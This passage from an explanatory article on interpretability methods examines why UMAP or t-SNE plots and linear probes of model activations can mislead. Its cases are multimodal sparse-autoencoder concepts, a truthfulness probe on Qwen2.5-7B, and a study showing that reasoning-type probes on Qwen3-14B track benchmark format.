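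The plot correctly shows which inputs activate a concept, but it is a poor guide to shared meaning. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the models share little meaning between images and text. Suppose the caption concept for bananas has a cosine of 0.3 with the image concept for bananas, but each has at least 15 closer neighbours of its own kind. At its usual setting, UMAP then has no link between the two concepts in its graph and may place them far apart, even though a cosine of 0.3 is about ten times what two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have.

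Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the concept directions in the original space. They projected all the image and text vectors onto each direction and measured how accurately the projections separated images from text. An accuracy near 1 means the direction mostly reflects modality, while one near 0.5 means the direction is almost unrelated to modality. Many of the most active concepts separated the two very accurately. But a substantial number were close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though most concepts were active for only one kind of input. The paper shows these results as histograms and gives no exact shares.

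A concept can be active only for images even though its direction fails to separate images from text, because the autoencoder's cut-off sets all but the largest activations to zero. Suppose that most images and captions score about 0 along a banana direction, photographs of bananas score 1.1, and captions about bananas score 0.9. With a cut-off at 1, the concept is active only for the photographs of bananas. But the direction is almost useless for separating images from captions in general, since most inputs of both kinds score about 0 and banana inputs of both kinds score high.

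However, a direction unrelated to modality could still lack shared meaning if it tracks something that varies only among images, such as blur. The researchers therefore also computed a bridge score for pairs of concepts, which multiplies how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine between their directions. In CLIP, this score linked a caption concept for bananas to several image concepts for bananas, even though they lay far from it in the UMAP plot.

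The bridge score can also mislead, because two concepts that are each active very often will often be active together, even if their meanings are unrelated. Comparing the score with one computed from randomly matched images and captions would correct for this. The examples of bananas, street signs and skateboarding are convincing, but the paper gives no measure of how common such links are.

In this case the plot and the linear test disagree only partly. Most of the learned concepts respond to one kind of input, and many of the strongest ones separate images from text. But distance in the UMAP plot does not imply a lack of shared meaning, because related directions can lie in different clusters.

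### When the plot and the probe agree

When a plot and a linear probe agree, researchers may treat each as confirmation of the other. In Aiersilan's t-SNE plot of layer-19 activations from Qwen2.5-7B, true and false answers form distinct clusters with a thin margin between them. Aiersilan takes such plots as confirmation that the probe found a real geometric separation and not an artefact of the classifier.

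The linear probe at that layer has an AUROC of 0.915. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 83% of answers correctly. Clusters with only a thin margin region between them would produce fewer errors. Either the t-SNE plot makes the classes look more distinct than they are, or the classes differ in ways that the linear probe does not use. Aiersilan also shows PCA plots, which illustrate linear separability better.

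The probe and the plot can also agree because both respond to the same confound. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked at whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (looking for the best explanation) differently. They took 250 problems of each kind from three existing benchmarks and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt.

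At layer 32 of 40, a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters, and a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. The kinds of reasoning were linearly separable, as the plot suggested. But each kind came from its own benchmark, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark would have the same labels and the same score.

To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from the benchmark it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

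This test would have given the same result even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning. Because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning coincide, subtracting a prediction based on the benchmark removes nearly all the difference between the class means, whatever caused it. A logistic probe can't do better than chance on classes with identical means. Its loss is convex, and its gradient at weights w = 0 is proportional to the differences between the means. If those differences are zero, the loss is lowest at w = 0, where the probe's output doesn't depend on its input.

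Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they suggest a milder version that subtracts only the effects of option count and response length. They tested whether option count explained the probe's accuracy by leaving out the abduction benchmark, which has two options per question instead of four. The probe still distinguished the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so option count can't fully explain its accuracy. Those two benchmarks also differ in subject matter and style.

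Their other evidence is suggestive at most. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, the closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, somewhat above chance. They also took problems the model had got wrong and steered it along the difference between class means. This corrected 40.0% of the problems, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. But the test covered at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

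The study shows that neither three clean clusters nor a perfect probe score is evidence of three kinds of reasoning when each kind of problem comes from a different source. It does not show that the model reasons in the same way on all three benchmarks. A fairer test would use the same layout, number of options and range of topics for all three kinds of problem. Another would compare different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues propose for LogiQA, their source of deduction problems.
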